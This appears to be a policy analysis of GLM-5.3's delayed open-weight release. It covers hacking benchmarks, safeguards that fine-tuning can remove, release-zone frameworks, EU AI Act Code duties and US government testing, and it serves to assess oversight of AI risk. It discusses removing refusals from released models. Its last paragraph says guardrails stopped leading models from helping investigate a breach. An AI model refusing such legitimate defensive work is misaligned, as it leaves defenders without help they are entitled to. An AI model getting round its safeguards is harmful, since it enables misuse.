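On 14 August 2026, Z.AI said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Only selected security partners could use the model in the meantime, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.AI also added safeguards meant to make the model reject malicious requests but still help with defensive testing.

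eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying a model's weights. Concordia AI works with Z.AI, so he isn't a neutral observer, though the claim is easy enough to disprove if it's wrong. The limits were temporary. OpenAI and Anthropic, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out, require organisations to register for the models that are best at exploiting flaws, and keep that requirement in place.

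The delay may have done more for defenders than for the model's own safeguards. Z.AI published a list of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. Fixing a flaw protects against every version of the model, including stripped ones, but two weeks is not long to fix so many. The new refusals will probably last only until someone fine-tunes them away, and Z.AI acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modify the model after release.

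It is also unclear whether the tests could have stopped the release. Z.AI announced the length of the delay in advance, which suggests that it expected to publish. Tse and colleagues write that the company released the weights only after completing its safety evaluations, but that doesn't mean the model passed them. The model card reports scores for coding, office tasks and hacking, but no refusal tests and no results for a stripped or further-trained copy.

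### What post-training added to GLM-5.3

The card does, however, contain evidence on how much dangerous skill further training can add, which the fine-tuning studies left open. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and Z.AI attributes every gain to post-training.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench (developing attacks on real flaws) | 24.4 | 54.4 |
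| ExploitGym (attack tasks solved within six hours, out of 869) | 39 | 130 |

If Z.AI tested both models in the same way, post-training more than doubled one measure of attack skill and more than tripled another. The weights of GLM-5.2 had been public since 16 June, about two months before the announcement, so in principle anyone with resources like Z.AI's could have tried the same post-training on them.

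By contrast, OpenAI's hacking training of gpt-oss raised the score by less than the measurement uncertainty. Z.AI may have had a stronger starting model, better training tasks or much more compute. The model card doesn't give the compute, so nobody can compare the effort with 1% of training or any other share. Still, the difference between the two results is a good reason not to generalise from OpenAI's null result to other models.

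Z.AI also writes that the model's hacking ability grew faster than it expected as post-training increased. Axios reports that the company trained GLM-5.3 on hacking tasks, so it must have expected some improvement, but it may not have expected this much. If Z.AI didn't foresee the gain, a short tampering test on GLM-5.2 would probably have missed it too.

GLM-5.3 is hard to compare with American models because different versions of a model can share one name. Axios reports that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on CyberGym. The scores were 84.5% and 83.8%, but the model card labels Fable 5's score "w/ fallback", meaning that Anthropic's older, weaker model may have answered some of the questions. With 1,507 tasks, each score also has a margin of error of almost 2 points. The result is therefore weak evidence of how GLM-5.3 compares with Fable 5 without Anthropic's filters. On ExploitBench,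 GLM-5.3 scored below both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

People began adapting GLM-5.3 soon after its weights came out. Its Hugging Face page shows 410,074 downloads in a month, and lists 37 quantized (compressed) versions and 3 fine-tuned ones. Few people have the hardware to retrain a model with 753 billion parameters, which probably explains why compressed copies are more common. A developer releasing a model of this size should test how both compression and fine-tuning affect its refusals.

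### Release zones from Concordia AI and Z.AI

The framework that Z.AI later published with Concordia AI sorts open-weight models into three zones.

| Zone | Condition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Remaining risk is broadly acceptable, including from uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned copies | Releases the weights, with documentation and monitoring of feedback |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take further measures | Releases in stages, limits access to vetted users, or offers an API while it evaluates releasing the weights |
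| Red | The model crosses a red line in a particular field, such as hacking or biology | Suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again |

A developer can hardly put a model in the green zone without testing modified copies, because the green-zone condition partly covers them. Tse and colleagues also call worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step for open-weight releases. This is the most direct statement of the requirement among the sources discussed here, and a company that releases frontier open-weight models helped write it.

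They don't set a compute budget, a minimum number of attempts or a passing score. The zone depends on an overall judgement about the model's capability, who might misuse it, where people will use it, and how well society could withstand the harm. The same model could move from red to yellow if defences improve. That is reasonable, but it gives developers a lot of discretion, and an outsider would struggle to show that a company had chosen the wrong zone.

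GLM-5.3's first two weeks look like yellow-zone treatment, and the framework uses them as an example of structured access. But giving partners early access doesn't change what a stripped copy can do. To justify full release after that, Z.AI would have needed to move the model into the green zone, either because tests of modified copies had gone well or because defenders had used the time well. The model card gives neither reason. The framework came out after the release, so Z.AI didn't breach it, and the company's next frontier model will be a fairer test of whether it follows the framework.

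If a model's weights are already public when it turns out to belong in the red zone, Tse and colleagues can recommend only responses by the wider ecosystem.

### The EU Code and the AI Act

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) describes how a provider of the most capable models can show that it meets its duties under the AI Act. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a provider signs. Following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

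According to Tse and colleagues, the Code requires evaluations, adversarial testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity from providers, including those that release open weights. These duties come from Article 55 of the Act, and the Code specifies details such as which versions to test.

Article 55 covers only models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has systemic risk, although it defines the term by whether a model matches or exceeds the most advanced ones. In a statement collected in *AI Act Documents*, people who drafted the safety chapter say they assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers.

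The compute threshold may exclude the one open-weight model with a published test of this kind. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b for 2.1 million chip-hours. At the speed assumed earlier, that comes to:

2.1 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is less than a third of the threshold. A regulator could still decide that such a model has systemic risk because of what it can do. But a training-compute threshold has the same weakness as a testing budget based on training compute, because under both, developers have to do the least for small, efficient models.

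### Which versions the Code covers

For risk assessment, the Code by Samwald and colleagues defines a "model" as all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions, the same versions with "limited or no" safeguards, and versions in wide use. The glossary defines the items after "including" as a minimum list, so a company that signs the Code can't meet it by testing only the version its customers will get.

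The Code's rules on elicitation cover versions given extra training for harm. Signatories have to use methods at least as good as those of the people who might realistically misuse the model. Fine-tuning is only an example of such a method, alongside tools, better prompts and more compute when the model is run. But people who misuse an open-weight model can fine-tune it, so a developer that only wrote prompts would be using weaker methods than theirs. Samwald and colleagues don't spell out that developers of open-weight models have to include fine-tuning in their tests, but it's hard to read the rule any other way.

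The Code also requires safeguards to be robust enough to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the developer plans to release the model. The more the developer's case for safety relies on these safeguards, the more thoroughly it must test them. OpenAI's approach to gpt-oss is consistent with this. OpenAI assumed that attackers could remove the model's refusals, so it had little reason to measure how long they would last.

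Before deciding that a risk is acceptable, signatories have to add a safety margin. It should allow for later improvements in capability, tests that failed to bring out everything the model could do, and safeguards that people get around. The Code doesn't specify how wide the margin should be.

If the risk is too high, the listed responses include restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. Withdrawal and recall are of little use once the weights are public. Samwald and colleagues also list a more realistic option, not publishing the weights at first.

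### Time, staff and compute for evaluators

The Code says that evaluation teams should get "adequate compute budgets", enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. Its glossary defines "appropriate" but not "adequate", and it gives no figure in FLOP, money or share of training compute. It also says they should have engineers to find software bugs and refusals that could lower the scores, and access to the model version with the fewest safeguards.

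Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for testing with most methods and for most risks. Z.AI's two-week delay included ten business days, although the company may have started testing before it announced the model.

An earlier version, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), went further and had signatories roughly match the effort they put into getting the best results in their leading non-safety research. It proposed measuring this effort in engineering hours, with a target of 75% of the hours spent on the largest non-safety project for the highest levels of risk and 33% for lower ones. The compute budget only had to be "adequate".

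The wording leaves it unclear which hours to compare. Suppose the largest project employs 20 engineers for a year at 1,800 hours each, or 36,000 hours in total. If all of those hours count, the 75% target is 27,000 hours, or 15 engineers working for a year. If only the hours spent on elicitation count, and there were 4,000 of them, the target is 3,000 hours.

With a clearer definition, this could have been a useful measure, because it counts the engineering time that a budget in FLOP leaves out. Comparing the effort with the company's own commercial projects also makes it harder to claim that good elicitation is impractical. But hours are easy to inflate and hard for outsiders to check.

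LexisNexis reports that the third draft, published on 11 March 2025, removed the performance indicators, including these targets, to give providers more freedom in how they achieve the Code's aims. The final text still requires developers to match the elicitation skills of likely attackers, but no longer mentions the developers' own leading research projects.

The final Code specifies an attacker's budget only in its rules against theft. Developers have to protect their models against outsiders comparable to ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on a single operation. They don't have to assume the same budget when they test for misuse, but they could, and it would be a demanding standard for a model like gpt-oss. If ten people each cost €8,000 a month for four months, €680,000 is left for computing. At €2 per chip-hour, that buys 340,000 chip-hours,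 or about 16% of what OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b.

### Reports to the AI Office and access for outsiders

Before putting a model on the market, signatories send a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these rules. The report must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when the developer has drawn out the model's full abilities. It must also explain how the developer drew out those abilities, how scores differ between versions, and what resources the evaluators had. These requirements are close to the two-part reporting that Bowen and colleagues proposed, and they cover several of the details needed to judge a null result.

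However, developers report to a regulator, and they have to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. They can also remove sensitive material, so the public may learn no more than before.

After release, signatories should give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model "if it exists". A developer that never made a helpful-only version has none to provide, but evaluators can make their own if the model's weights are open.

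A signatory can skip outside evaluation and this free access if its new model is no riskier than an earlier one it has already judged safe. The new model must score no higher on simple benchmarks, and there must be no known difference between the two that could materially raise the risk. A developer probably couldn't use this exemption to publish a model's weights if the earlier model was closed, because the Code lists the method of release and the ease of removing safeguards as sources of risk.

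Signatories also have to protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them, unless the weights of a more capable model are already public. This appears to apply to each version separately. If so, a developer that published the ordinary weights would still have to guard a copy it trained to be more dangerous. The second draft was more explicit, requiring stronger security whenever elicitation makes a model better at causing harm.

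### Testing by the US government

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finished assessing the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after the weights were released. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months older.

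The assessment came too late to affect the release of GLM-5.2, but it could have informed decisions about the next release. It also shows that a closed model with strong hacking skills may soon be followed by an open one that anybody can retrain. A developer that tests its closed model without safeguards may be seeing what open models will soon be able to do.

Axios reported in August 2026 that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models as they catch up with closed ones. Any such rule would also affect defenders. When Hugging Face investigated a breach involving OpenAI's models, guardrails prevented leading American models from helping, so the company used GLM-5.2 instead.
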